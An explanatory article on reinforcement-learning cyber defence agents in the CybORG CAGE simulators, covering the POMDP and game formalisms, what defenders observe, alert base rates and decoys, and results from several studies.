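# What defending agents can and cannot see about attackers in partially observable multi-agent environments

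## What is a defending agent, and why can it not see the attacker?

A defending agent is a program that protects a computer network by choosing, at each step, which machines to inspect, clean, reinstall or disconnect. Like a human security analyst, it works from alerts and logs, without a list of the machines an attacker controls. The attacker breaks in and spreads from machine to machine, while ordinary users do their jobs and sometimes do things that look like an attack. Research simulators represent all three as software agents and colour the defender blue, the attacker red and the users green.

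The field is called autonomous cyber defence, and it is younger than the use of AI in security generally. Lohn, Knack and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Cyber Defence*, distinguished autonomy for detection (spotting and analysing attacks) from autonomy for action (responding to them). Most AI work until then had gone into detection and left the response to people, and they found no autonomous defence system in operational use. Companies do automate some responses with "playbooks", fixed rules that isolate or reinstall a machine when a known signature turns up, and researchers aim to replace these with learned rules. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, knew of no defender in production whose responses came from reinforcement learning, the method most researchers have settled on. The need is pressing because attackers have sped up. Johnson (2026) reports in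 *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, carried out quickly, persistently and at low cost.

### One intrusion

Under the rules of TTCP's *CAGE Challenge 4*, a 2024 competition for programs that defend a simulated military base, a typical intrusion could begin when a clerk opens a phishing email. (TTCP, The Technical Cooperation Program, is a defence research partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States.) The attacker gains a foothold, meaning it can run programs on the clerk's computer. It then spends one time step looking for other machines nearby, picks a server, and probes it to learn which services are running. A quick, noisy probe takes one step and a quiet one takes three. Breaking in through a weak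 service takes four more steps, and raising its privileges to "root", meaning full control of the machine, takes two. With root access, the attacker can stop the server's work in another two steps, an action the challenge calls Impact. By the quiet route, if nothing fails, the attacker gets from the clerk's computer to stopping the server's work in twelve steps of a 500-step episode.

To stop this, the defender can examine a machine more closely (two steps), kill suspicious processes (three steps) or restore the machine to a known good state (five steps). If it knew that the attacker controlled the clerk's computer, it could easily choose to restore it and accept that the clerk would lose a little working time.

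A defending agent cannot tell from an alert alone whether an attacker caused it. In CAGE 4, an alert about a clerk's computer might come from the attacker or from the clerk copying files to a colleague, since user agents occasionally set off false alerts this way. A defender that restored every machine with an alert would keep interrupting users' work, and the rules deduct points whenever a user cannot work. Even after the defenders remove the attacker from their machines, it can try again, because it keeps a permanent foothold in a contractor's network that no agent defends.

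### Why the true state stays hidden

The "state" of a network is everything about it that could affect what happens next, including who controls each machine. One workstation's disk alone may hold a terabyte of it, according to *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026), the write-up of a workshop of 25 specialists. The rest is spread over many devices that share no common clock. Each device runs hundreds of processes at once, and packets arrive late, out of order or not at all, so even a defender with every log from every machine would have trouble reconstructing the state at a single instant. In practice the defender gets a summary, which may be as little as one bit per machine recording whether some sensor has raised a flag.

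All of that would be true even in a network with no enemies, but an intruder makes things worse by choosing what to leave in the logs. In CAGE 4, the attacker can do this with the quiet probe or with an action called Withdraw, which erases its presence from a machine. Real intruders can be far more patient than simulated ones. Hicks and colleagues mention groups that enter a network months or years before they strike. Analysts told Johnson that hackers increasingly build new malware for each target, so defenders can no longer recognise them by their tools.

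Not every attacker tries to hide, though. In the same article, the British officials observe that fast, large-scale attacks generate a lot of noise, which defenders can track. Attackers have to trade speed against stealth, in real attacks as in the simulator, and how much a defender can see depends partly on which they favor.

Better sensors would reduce the part of the problem that comes from scale, but they would help less against an opponent who adapts to them. They would also produce more alerts to read, which is not purely a benefit. Rice and colleagues describe security staff who see intrusions through alerts that are mostly noise, and who incur a cost for each response whether or not the machine was compromised.

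### Learning by trial and error

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by letting it act and scoring the results. At each time step the agent takes an action, then receives an observation and a numerical reward. Its policy, here usually a neural network, maps what it has observed to its next action. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the expected sum r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where r₁ is the next reward and r₂ is the one after it. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. One run from start to finish is called an episode.

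Somebody has to write the reward, and its values reflect that person's judgment. Hicks and colleagues give an illustrative set: −2 when a machine is compromised, −1 for restoring one, and +0.1 for leaving things alone. These values penalise two needless restores about as heavily as one compromise, even if the network's owner would weigh them differently. Human assumptions therefore enter through the reward, and also through the simulator in which the agent practises. Hicks and colleagues seem a little generous, then, when they say the great advantage of reinforcement learning is that the agent relies on no prior human knowledge. They value this because attackers so often exploit the assumptions of the people who designed a system.

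A defending agent has to practise in a simulator because it learns by trial and error. No one will allow it to make the many mistakes this takes on a network that people depend on, or arrange a steady supply of real intrusions. Most published work therefore trains and compares its agents in a handful of simulators. The most used is CybORG (Cyber Operations Research Gym), which TTCP released in August 2021 with the first of its CAGE (Cyber Autonomy Gym for Experimentation) challenges. According to TTCP's *CAGE Challenge* page, the first competition ran from August 2021 to February 2022, the second from April to July 2022, and the third from September 2022 to February 2023. CAGE 4 ran from 20 February to 10 May 2024.

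CAGE 1 and CAGE 2 each had a single defender on a small office network. CAGE 2, which later research has used most, has three subnets, an attacker who starts with full control of one user's machine, and a defender who picks one of 145 actions each step. CAGE 3 moved to a network of drones with several defenders. CAGE 4 returned to an office-style network, but made it much larger and divided it among five defenders.

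### From a decision process to a game

The simplest formal model of such a problem is the Markov decision process (MDP), written (S, A, P, R, γ). S is the set of possible states, A the set of actions, R the rewards and γ the discount factor. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the network moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. The model assumes the Markov property, which means that the future depends only on the present state and action. An agent in an MDP sees the state at every step, so a defender would always know which machines the attacker holds.

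In a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, the agent no longer sees the state directly. The control theorist Karl Johan Åström set out the general idea in 1965. The tuple becomes (S, A, P, R, Ω, O, γ), where Ω is the set of possible observations and O(o | s, a) is the probability of receiving observation o given state s and action a. In a network, O describes how reliable the alerts are. The defender will get false alarms if O gives some probability to an alert when a machine is clean, and will miss intrusions if O gives some probability to silence when a machine is compromised. The rewards still depend on the true state. In CAGE 2 the defender loses 0.1 points at every step for each additional user machine under the attacker's full control, but it cannot reliably tell from its observations which machines those are.

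In a POMDP, a single observation is no longer enough for a defender to determine the network's state, so a good policy has to use the history of observations, often summarized as a belief state, which assigns a probability to each possible state. Some actions also become worth taking purely for the information they provide. Examining a machine doesn't remove an intruder, so it would be a wasted step in an MDP, but it can be the best action available in a POMDP.

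With several defenders, the model is a decentralised POMDP (Dec-POMDP), written (I, S, {Aᵢ}, P, R, {Ωᵢ}, O, γ). I is the list of agents, and each agent i has its own actions Aᵢ and observations Ωᵢ. P and O depend on the combined actions of all the agents, but there is still only one reward, shared by the whole team. The five CAGE 4 defenders fit this description, since each watches its own part of the network and all of them lose points together. Each defender must allow for the attacker it cannot see and for what its teammates have seen and are about to do.

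A Dec-POMDP cannot represent an opponent because all its agents share one reward. Giving each agent its own reward Rᵢ produces a partially observable stochastic game: (I, S, {Aᵢ}, P, {Rᵢ}, {Ωᵢ}, O, γ). Lloyd Shapley had introduced stochastic games in the early 1950s, with a state that all players could see. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) describes CAGE 2 with a similar tuple, but merges P and O into one function that gives the joint probability of the next state and every agent's observations.

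Giving agents separate rewards instead of a shared one changes what counts as a solution. In a POMDP, one can look for a policy that reaches the best achievable score. In a game, the best defence and the best attack depend on each other, so theorists look for an equilibrium, a set of policies from which no player gains by changing only its own. The attacker's view is also incomplete. Defenders in CAGE 4 can set up decoys, fake services that no user ever contacts, and the attacker cannot be sure which services are real. It can test them, but the test misses half of the decoys and wrongly flags one genuine service in ten.

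### How the game becomes a POMDP again

Most research does not try to solve the game. Hicks and colleagues describe the usual arrangement: "the environment" covers everything except the defender, users and attacker included, and the attacker follows a fixed strategy. The mathematics of this step is short. Suppose the attacker, in state s, takes action b with a known probability π(b | s), and count the attacker's own memory as part of s. The defender then faces the transition probabilities

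P′(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π(b | s) · P(s′ | s, a, b),

which average over everything the attacker might do. The same trick absorbs the users. What remains is an ordinary POMDP if there is one defender, or a Dec-POMDP if there are five. The attacker still reacts to events on the network, and will go back for a machine it has lost, but it never changes its strategy because of how the defender plays.

The standard attacker in CAGE 4 chooses its actions using a table of probabilities, which Rice and colleagues reproduce. When it has ordinary user access to a machine and has not yet scanned the surrounding subnet, it is equally likely to scan or to try for root access. Once it has root access and has finished the scan, it is equally likely to choose Impact or a milder action that degrades the service for users.

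CAGE 2 had three scripted attackers. B-line knows the layout of the network and takes the shortest path to the key server, Meander explores each subnet thoroughly before moving on, and Sleep does nothing, to test whether the defender leaves a quiet network alone. A defender that does not know which attacker it faces has one more hidden fact to infer. Many entrants built "hierarchical" agents, in which one component worked out which script was running and then handed control to a policy trained against that script. Kiely and colleagues found that these agents did best in most of the trials.

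This works because the list of attackers is short and known in advance. Even so, results could vary widely between scripts. One hierarchical entry lost about 17 points over 100 steps against B-line and about 58 against Meander, while the top entry in the organisers' table lost about 14 and 17. Kiely and colleagues also concluded that a policy trained against one attacker does poorly against the others, and that a policy trained against all of them does worse against each than a specialist would. Hicks and colleagues accept fixed attackers for early experiments because they make debugging easier, but expect defenders trained only on them to transfer badly to real networks. They want simulators to include attackers that switch strategy partway through or, where feasible, learn alongside the defender. An attacker that learns cannot be averaged into P′, because π changes as the defender changes.

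## What does a defending agent observe?

In a POMDP, a defender learns about the network only through its observations, and in a simulator the programmers decide what those contain. CAGE 4 is a good main example because its organisers published the contents entry by entry. CybORG produces each observation in two forms. The raw form is a nested dictionary with an entry for each machine where something has happened. At the start of an episode it covers every machine the defender protects, with its operating system, address, user accounts and running processes. After that it is often almost empty. The CAGE Challenge's *Observations* tutorial shows that on a step without events, it holds only the defender's last action and whether that action worked.

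A standard neural network needs a fixed number of inputs, so CybORG also supplies a "wrapper", a piece of code that turns each dictionary into a vector, or row of numbers. According to the CAGE Challenge's *BlueFlatWrapper* page, keeping the meaning of each position in the vector the same from one run to the next is critical for reinforcement learning. Wang and Dechene (2024) trained their CAGE 4 defenders on vector observations in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic in Autonomous Cyber Defense*.

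### The vector, entry by entry

The length of the row follows from a formula in the CAGE Challenge rules. Let S be the number of subnets, always 9, and let H be the largest number of machines a subnet can have, which is 16 (six servers and ten user machines). If a defender protects n subnets, its row has

1 + n(3S + 2H) + 32

entries. Four of the five defenders protect one subnet each and receive 92 numbers. The fifth protects the three subnets of the headquarters and receives 210.

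| Content | Entries, one subnet | Entries, three subnets |
|---|---|---|
| Mission phase (0, 1 or 2) | 1 | 1 |
| Which subnet this is | 9 | 27 |
| Subnets now blocked | 9 | 27 |
| Subnets that policy says to block | 9 | 27 |
| Suspicious process, one flag per machine | 16 | 48 |
| Suspicious connection, one flag per machine | 16 | 48 |
| Messages from the other four defenders | 32 | 32 |
| Total | 92 | 210 |

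The mission phase matters because the penalties change from phase to phase. In Operational Zone A, the defenders lose 1 point for each piece of local work a user fails to finish in the opening phase, and 10 points while that zone's mission is active. The policy entries mark the subnets that should be cut off in the current phase, and the blocked entries mark those that are, so a defender can find a wrongly open link by comparing the two. The messages are four sets of eight bits. The entrants decide what the bits mean, and the bits stay at zero if nobody uses them.

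All of that is exact information about the defenders' own side. Only the two flags per machine come from sensors that might have detected the attacker. One flag turns to 1 when a sensor reports a suspicious new process during the step, and the other when a sensor reports a suspicious network connection. The documentation labels both kinds of event "malicious", which is too strong because ordinary users can also trigger alerts.

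Most entries in the row are usually zero. In an example from CAGE Challenge's *Getting Started With CybORG*, taken just after the start of an episode, 89 of the 92 entries are zero. CAGE 4 varies the network from episode to episode, with one to six servers and three to ten user machines in each zone, and the slots of machines that don't exist stay at zero throughout. Two zeros can therefore mean a quiet machine, a machine whose intruder made no noise during this step, or no machine at all. The list of available actions shows which machines are absent, because it marks actions on them as invalid. Wang and Dechene barred their agents from choosing invalid actions during training.

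### A break-in as the defender receives it

The CAGE Challenge's *Monitor* tutorial follows the defender of a subnet called Restricted Zone A. The user agents are inactive, so any alert must come from the attacker, who starts in the contractor's network. For 126 steps the defender's observations contain no events. At step 127 they show suspicious connections at the subnet's router and one of its servers, and a new process on the server. The attacker has broken into the server and can now run programs on it with an ordinary user's rights. According to the CAGE Challenge's *Exploit Remote Service*, CybORG's attackers must scan a machine's services before exploiting one, so an earlier scan of this server must have gone unreported.

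The raw record of step 127 includes the address at the other end of the connection, 10.0.96.73. In the CAGE Challenge's *Privilege Escalate* tutorial, which uses the same random seed, this is the address of the machine in the contractor's network where the attacker begins. The vector reduces the same event to two 1s in the server's slots, without the address. A program that reads the vector therefore cannot tell which link the attack came through, while one that reads the raw record could block traffic from that network in one step if it judged this worth the disruption to legitimate users.

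In a second run, the tutorial deactivates the attacker and activates the users. The first event, at step 51, is a single connection on a user's machine, with no remote address and no new process. It sets the same connection flag in the vector as the break-in did.

### How often an action raises an alert

How useful a flag is depends partly on how often each side triggers one. The CAGE 4 rules list the following flag probabilities and the number of steps each action takes.

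| Action | Taken by | Steps | Stated chance of an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast scan of a machine's services | Attacker | 1 | 75% |
| Slow scan of a machine's services | Attacker | 3 | 25% |
| Search for machines on a subnet | Attacker | 1 | None |
| Break-in through a weak service | Attacker | 4 | None |
| Raising privileges to root | Attacker | 2 | None |
| Stopping or degrading a service | Attacker | 2 | None |
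| Using a service on a server | User | 1 | 1% |
| Local work | User | 1 | 1% |

An attacker that scans ten machines quickly needs ten steps and sets off seven or eight alerts on average. Scanning them slowly takes thirty steps and sets off two or three.

A 1% chance of a false alert per action adds up when a network has many users. The CAGE Challenge's *Agents* tutorial shows what all 48 users of one network did in a single step: 15 were contacting a service, 14 were working locally and 19 were idle. If that step is typical, the 29 actions would produce a false alert somewhere on the network every three or four steps on average, or about 145 in a 500-step episode. Some of these would occur in the contractor's network, where no defender would receive them.

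The table's "None" beside the break-in seems to conflict with the *Monitor* tutorial, where a break-in raised three events at once. The tutorial is better evidence on this point because it prints the simulator's own output, but a single run cannot establish the missing probability. Neither the rules nor the tutorials show an alert when an attacker moves from user access to root. If there is none, the attacker can take full control of a machine while both of its flags stay at zero.

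The documents also give different durations for the same actions. A break-in takes four steps in the rules and three in the *Exploit Remote Service* tutorial. A slow scan takes three steps in the rules and five in the run printed in the *Agents* tutorial. Anyone who needs exact timings will have to measure them in the code.

### What a closer look costs

Three of a defender's actions exist mainly to gather information. CybORG runs one of them, Monitor, for every defender at the end of each step, and choosing it deliberately has no further effect. Monitor covers only new connections and new processes from the current step, because the simulator then deletes the events from the machine, as the CAGE Challenge's *Monitor* reference page explains. A defender therefore loses any alert it does not store. This matters more because a defender cannot cancel an action once it has begun. While it takes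 five steps to restore one machine, alerts from the others appear and are deleted, and a policy that reads only the latest observation will choose its next action without them.

The Analyse action takes two steps and searches one machine for malicious files. In the CAGE Challenge's *Analyse* tutorial, it finds a file called cmd.sh after a break-in and a second file, escalate.sh, once the attacker has gained root access. At that point the defender needs Restore to evict the attacker, because Remove, which kills suspicious processes, works only against an intruder with user access. The rules describe Remove as trying to stop the processes Monitor has identified, so an intruder whose processes Monitor never flagged would presumably survive it.

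Analysing a machine before acting on it saves time only if the machine turns out to be clean, in which case the defender spends two steps instead of the five a restore takes. Analyse followed by Remove also takes five steps, and Analyse followed by Restore takes seven. The larger benefit is to the machine's user, who cannot work during a restore. Analysing every machine would take too long. A defender with a full subnet of 16 machines would need 32 steps to analyse each one once, while the attacker's quiet route from a clerk's computer to a stopped server takes about twelve. The headquarters defender could have 48 machines, which would take 96 steps.

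The standard vector has no entry for files, so an agent that reads only the vector spends two steps on Analyse and then receives the same flags it would have received anyway. Entrants could avoid this by writing their own encoding, since CybORG also gives them the raw record.

DeployDecoy also takes two steps and sets up a decoy on a chosen machine. If the attacker discovers the decoy or tries to exploit it, the defender receives an alert, and the exploit fails automatically. Users never contact decoys, so a defender that knows a decoy caused the alert can be sure an attacker triggered it. The vector has no entry for decoys either, so the agent has to remember where it put them, and their alerts can appear only in the same two flags as everything else.

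### What stays out of sight

Most of these limits don't apply to the attacker. When it gains root access, its observation shows the user name on its session change to "root". Defenders don't receive that record. Their observations also don't include which machines the attacker controls, what it plans to do next, or how many attackers there are. CAGE 4 always has six attacking agents, with one active at the start and at most one in each zone. Another can become active when a user opens a phishing email or contacts a compromised service. The email is a hidden part of the user's local work and isn't on the simulator's list of actions, so a defender can detect it only through later alerts, if there are any.

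Wang and Dechene point out that each defender observes only its own subnet. It can learn about other subnets only through the 32 message bits, and only if the defenders have an agreed way of using those bits. An attack from the undefended contractor network becomes visible to a defender only when it reaches a machine in that defender's own zone.

The standard vector also leaves out whether the defender's last action worked, which the raw record includes. After trying to remove an intruder, an agent that reads only the vector has to judge the result from whether more alerts follow.

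### One defender and a small network

CAGE 2 gives its single defender a view of the whole network, which has only 13 machines. The usual encoding has four bits per machine, 52 in all. Two bits record the latest activity seen on the machine (none, a scan or an exploit), and the other two record how badly compromised it appears to be (not at all, at user level, at root level, or unknown). The second pair is much more useful than anything in CAGE 4's standard vector because it keeps the results of past investigations from step to step, so the agent does not have to remember them, and because it distinguishes user access from root access.

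The true state is still hidden. *Ask the Expert* (Martinez, Satyam and colleagues, 2026), which trained defenders on CAGE 1 and CAGE 2, describes observations that come late and reflect the consequences of a compromise. The defender never receives the attacker's internal state or plan. The delay matters even on a network this small. According to notes on a repaired version of CAGE 2, indexed by Ecosyste.ms, the defender does not see the result of an attacker's action until the following step, when the attacker may already have a foothold in the next subnet.

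A list with a fixed place for every machine suits CAGE 2 because the network never changes. Adding a machine would make the list longer, and the trained neural network could no longer accept it as input. CAGE 4 handles this by reserving 16 slots per subnet and leaving some of them empty. *An Attentive Graph Agent for Topology-Adaptive Cyber Defence* (2025) instead gives its CAGE 2 defender low-level network information as a graph, with machines as nodes and the relationships between them as links, which the defender processes with a neural network built for graphs. The paper's hypothesis is that an agent given a flat list has to learn the network's layout by trial and error and may overlook relationships between machines. Hicks and colleagues recommend designs of this kind for networks that vary, because the same calculation applies to every machine, whatever their number and order.

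### Too much information, and too little

Participants in the November 2025 workshop that Hicks and colleagues wrote up had two opposing complaints about observations in simulators. The first is that some observations are "magic", meaning that the programmers copied them from the simulator's internal state although no real monitoring system could reliably supply them. The plainest example is an entry that lists whether a machine is compromised. An agent trained with such an entry learns to depend on it but won't have it on a real network.

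Hidden information can easily reach the defender by accident. Martinez and colleagues use a breakdown of the reward to identify which machines the attacker has compromised, and they describe the breakdown as visible to the defender. But a CAGE 2 reward depends on the true state of the network, so a machine-by-machine breakdown can reveal an intrusion that raised no alert. They use the breakdown only in training, to choose when to ask a language model for advice, and the finished defender works without it. On a real network, nobody could compute that reward without already knowing where the intruder was.

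The workshop also criticized observations that contain too little information. A security analyst can read logs, look up addresses and open files, while an agent that receives a bit or two per machine has far less to work with than the analyst it is supposed to help or replace. Such encodings also make it hard for a reader to see what the defender is assumed to know. Hicks and colleagues advise including whatever a defender could reasonably obtain, with realistic noise and delay, so that the present observation comes as close as possible to being enough to predict what happens next. They also warn that irrelevant inputs make learning harder and give an attacker more to interfere with.

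CAGE 4's flags come from simulated events and include false alarms and misses, so they are not magic in the workshop's sense. The files are closer to magic because, although a real scanner could find malware on a disk, real intruders do not leave a file called escalate.sh each time they gain root access. The complaint of thinness applies much more to the standard vector than to the simulator, whose raw record includes the remote addresses, files and action outcomes that the vector drops.

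Hicks and colleagues' example of good practice is Cyberwheel, an environment that includes both a simulator and an emulator, which runs real software on virtual machines. Its developers had tried to extend the CAGE 2 version of CybORG and listed six problems with it, including that its observations scale poorly to larger networks. Cyberwheel takes its observations from existing detection tools, so the agent misses any attack the tools would miss and has to cope with their false alarms. This rules out entries that no sensor could produce and gives the agent whatever detail the tools provide. The results also depend on the choice of tools, because an agent trained on one detection system's alerts may not do well with another's. Anyone who adopts this approach still has to decide which sensors the defended network will have.

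## Can a defender tell an attacker from an ordinary user?

A single alert usually isn't enough for a defender to tell an attacker from an ordinary user. Almost everything that happens on a network is harmless, so a sensor that wrongly flags one harmless action in a hundred can still produce mostly false alarms. How hard it is to tell the two apart depends on how often users and the attacker each trip the sensors, and on whether the defender has any evidence that users can't produce by accident. CAGE 4 is a convenient place to work this out because its organisers published most of the rates.

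### What users add to the picture

According to the CAGE Challenge's *EnterpriseGreenAgent* page, a CAGE 4 user agent randomly chooses at each step to work on its own machine, contact a service or sleep. Whenever the user is active, there is a 1% chance of a false alert. Local work also carries, by default, a 1% chance that the user opens a phishing email, which can give the attacker a foothold on that machine.

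Six users in a zone set off about 20 false alerts and open about 10 phishing emails in a 500-step episode. The documentation doesn't make clear how many of those emails give the attacker a working foothold. The defender sees the false alerts, which are harmless, but not the opened emails, which can let the attacker in.

According to the CAGE Challenge's *Agents* tutorial, most of the defenders' reward also comes from how their action or inaction affects users while attackers are present. The defenders lose points when users cannot work and when a user contacts a service the attacker has compromised. The penalty for a failed piece of work is the same whether the attacker degraded the machine or the defender was reinstalling it.

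### The base-rate problem

Security researchers faced this problem long before anyone trained a defending agent. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) begins with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for both sick and healthy people, and a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Most people guess that someone who tests positive is almost certainly ill, but the chance is about 1%. Among a million people, 100 are ill and 99 of them test positive, while 9,999 of the 999,900 healthy people also test positive. The mistake is to ignore the base rate, which is how common the disease is among everyone tested.

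For intrusions, write I for an intrusion and A for an alarm. Bayes' theorem gives the probability that an alarm is genuine:

P(I | A) = P(I) · P(A | I) / [P(I) · P(A | I) + P(not I) · P(A | not I)]

P(A | I) is the detection rate and P(A | not I) is the false alarm rate. Axelsson imagined a small site with a few dozen computers that produce a million log records a day. The site has two intrusions a day, each affecting about ten records. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions.

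If the detector catches every intrusion and wrongly flags one harmless event in 100,000, it raises two genuine alarms and one false one each day, so 66% of its alarms are genuine. If it catches only 70% of intrusions, 58% are genuine. But if it flags one harmless event in 1,000, it raises about 100 false alarms a day, and only 2% of its alarms are genuine even if it catches every intrusion. Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate limits an intrusion detector much more than its ability to recognise attacks. He compared published results for several detectors and found that some had false alarm rates between ten and a thousand times higher than his site could tolerate, though the best came close to a tolerable rate.

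He worried about the person reading the alarms. He found no experiments on security staff, but studies of power station and paper mill operators suggested that they stop trusting an alarm well before half its warnings are false. He also passed on old security lore that an intruder should tackle an alarm system during working hours, when the guards are used to its false alarms.

A program can learn to ignore alerts without getting bored. If acting on alerts rarely increases its reward, reinforcement learning will push its policy towards ignoring them, which may be the right response to those alerts.

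### The same calculation for CAGE 4

The largest zone in CAGE 4 has 16 machines. If a user acts on every machine at every step, the users take 8,000 actions in a 500-step episode and set off 80 false alerts on average. As an illustration, suppose the attacker scans one machine in the zone every 50 steps, or ten times in the episode. Slow scans each have a 25% chance of raising an alert, so ten of them produce 2.5 genuine alerts on average. Fast scans have a 75% chance, so ten produce 7.5. The chance that any one alert came from a scan is therefore about 3% if the scans are slow (2.5 out of 82.5) and about 9% if they are fast (7.5 out of 87.5).

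A fast scan is 75 times as likely as a user's action to raise one of these alerts, but there are 800 user actions for every fast scan, so an alert is still more likely to come from a user. Even if the sensor caught every fast scan, the probability that an alert came from one would rise only to 11%. To make the two sources equally likely, the designers would have to cut the false alert rate from 1% to just under 0.1%.

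Eighty false alerts is the maximum, because users sleep a third of the time and most zones are smaller. The *Agents* tutorial has 48 users across the eight zones that contain machines, an average of six per zone. The table still assumes ten scans but varies the number of users.

| Users in the zone | False alerts per episode | Alert came from a slow scan | Alert came from a fast scan |
|---|---|---|---|
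| 16, always busy | 80 | 3% | 9% |
| 16, asleep a third of the time | 53 | 4% | 12% |
| 6, asleep a third of the time | 20 | 11% | 27% |

The other assumption matters at least as much. In a 20-step run printed in the same tutorial, the standard attacker started five scans, three fast and two slow. If it kept up that pace for a whole episode in a zone of six users, it would set off about 69 alerts while the users set off 20, so more than three in four alerts would be genuine. The pace is unlikely to last, because that run covers the opening reconnaissance of a network nobody defends. In the break-in described in the previous section, the defended zone went 126 steps without an alert. An alert can therefore be strong evidence during a noisy attack but nearly worthless during a quiet one, and the defender isn't told which kind of attack it faces.

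Even a genuine scan alert shows only that the attacker has scanned a machine, not that the attacker controls it, and restoring a machine that has only been scanned achieves nothing. Phishing may also let the attacker control a large share of machines, whether or not they trigger scan alerts. If every opened email gave the attacker a foothold, about four in five user machines would be compromised at least once during an episode. A defender that investigated a false alert would then sometimes find an intruder by chance.

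The absence of alerts is also weak evidence that a machine is safe. Most machines without alerts are fine because most machines are fine most of the time. But three in four slow scans go unreported, and an attacker already on a machine may do nothing that a sensor detects. The next section explains how a defender can do better by combining alerts over many steps.

### Evidence that users cannot produce

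If harmless activity never raises a certain kind of alarm, P(A | not I) is zero, so by Bayes' theorem P(I | A) equals 1, however rare intrusions are and however often the sensor misses them. Decoys can provide this kind of alarm. Users never contact them, so the CAGE Challenge rules describe any contact as an "unambiguous indicator" of the attacker.

A scan alert identifies the machine that was contacted, while the raw record of a decoy contact can include the address the contact came from, which belongs to a machine the attacker already controls. The defender can then clean up that machine or, if it is in someone else's zone, close a link.

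Decoys are also better at catching quiet attackers. Under the rules, the defender gets an alert when an attacker discovers a decoy or tries to exploit one, so a slow scan of a machine with a decoy shouldn't have the usual 75% chance of going unseen.

An agent that reads only the standard vector can't tell a decoy's alert from one set off by the machine's ordinary user, so it can't be certain that the alert came from an attacker. Each decoy takes two steps to place, covers only the machine it sits on, and detects nothing until an attacker touches it. Putting decoys on three of a zone's nine machines takes six steps, and an attacker that picks its first machine at random still has a two in three chance of missing them on that try.

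Malicious files are also reliable signs of an attacker, which security staff call "indicators of compromise". In CAGE 4, the files that Analyse finds come from break-ins, so a user who copies something to a colleague doesn't leave one. But the defender has to guess which machine to search, and a machine the attacker has only scanned won't have any.

### A team built around strong evidence

Singh, Rathbun and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Network Defense*, built a CAGE 4 team that treats strong and weak evidence differently. They first posted the work in 2024. Each of the five defenders has a master policy that picks one of three specialists at each decision:

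| Specialist | What it can do | What it looks at |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Analyse a machine, set up a decoy | Suspicious events, indicators on machines |
| Recover | Remove processes, restore a machine | Indicators on machines |
| Control traffic | Block or allow links between zones | Subnet information, indicators from the network |

Ordinary alerts go to the specialist that can investigate with little effort. The specialist that can interrupt users' work handles only machines with clear signs of compromise. If the split works as intended, a false alert takes some of the defender's time but doesn't disrupt the user.

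To supply the evidence, Singh and colleagues added three things to the standard observation: a memory that kept alerts from vanishing after one step, a record of whether Analyse had found malicious files on a machine, and the address of any compromised machine that had contacted a decoy.

The file evidence bears directly on whether an intruder has broken into a given machine, which the Recover specialist has to determine. The memory only preserves evidence that was already weak, and the decoy signal arrives only when an attacker interacts with a decoy. The file evidence would be less reliable on a real network, because a malware scanner would miss some malicious files and sometimes flag innocent ones. These errors would bring back the base-rate problem.

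Singh and colleagues first trained the specialists, then used fixed, hand-written rules to choose among them. This version, which they call the expert, lost about 130 points per episode, the best result of the methods they compared. In a second version, they froze the specialists and trained the master policy to choose. That team scored about the same as a plain team in which each defender independently learned a single policy. The plain team lost about 182 points, but the second version's master policy trained three to five times faster.

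The score combines all the defenders' losses into one number, so it doesn't show how often a team restored a clean machine. Singh and colleagues therefore also measured how often their teams restored infected machines and how often they restored clean ones. They report significant improvements over ordinary multi-agent methods on these and similar measures.

### Training defenders on noisier alerts

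The calculations above take the false alert rate as given, but an early experiment varied it. In *Learning automated defense strategies using graph-based cyber attack simulations* (2023), Nyberg and Johnson modelled an attack as a graph whose nodes are steps, such as guessing a password, that make further steps possible. Four of the nodes were "flags" that the attacker tried to capture. The defender could switch on defences that blocked particular steps, but received a penalty for every time step each defence stayed on. A simulated detector reported which steps the attacker had completed, and the researchers set how often it falsely reported a step and how often it missed one.

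They tried 15 combinations of the two error rates, training and testing a separate defender for each. They compared these defenders with one that acts at random and with a "tripwire", which switches on a defence whenever the detector reports a step that the defence would have blocked. Averaged over all the combinations, the learned defenders scored −50, the tripwire −73 and the random defender −72. Trusting every alert was therefore no better on average than acting at random, though the average includes some very inaccurate detectors.

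Both the learned defenders and the tripwire did worse as false alerts increased. As missed alerts increased, the tripwire's performance fell quickly, while the learned defenders' fell much less. At the two settings with the most false alerts and no missed ones, the learned defenders had no statistically significant advantage. A likely reason is that when the detector reports nearly everything, its alerts carry little information, and switching on defences early works about as well as anything else.

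The setting is small and very unlike a real network. The graph had only a few steps, episodes lasted about 13 time steps, and defences could not be switched off once on. When Nyberg and Johnson tested larger graphs, the tripwire beat the learned policy on every graph with more than 20 steps. They also tested each policy only at the noise level it had trained on, so the results don't show what happens when real alerts are noisier than the training data. The errors were also randomly generated, whereas people with habits cause real false alerts.

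Experiments that add user agents are newer but cruder, because they tend to switch users on or off without varying how noisy they are. *Learning to Communicate in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Contractor, Li and Al Mallah, 2025) did this in CybORG, on a small network with three subnets and a defender in each. It trained some teams with DIAL, in which defenders learn to send each other one-bit messages, and others with QMIX, which draws on the full state of the network during training. Sensors caught half of the attacker's activity, and episodes lasted 30 steps.

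| Team | Without a user agent | With a user agent |
|---|---|---|
| DIAL | −3.6 | −18.4 |
| QMIX | −7.8 | −32.7 |

Adding the ordinary user made losses four to five times larger. Contractor and colleagues attribute the extra penalties to the time and resources spent on false positives, and the rules of their game make this plausible. A defender can use Remove or Restore only after a detection, so a false alert makes a needless cleanup possible. The defender loses 0.5 points for each unnecessary Remove or Analyse, and the penalty for a Restore rises with the machine's importance.

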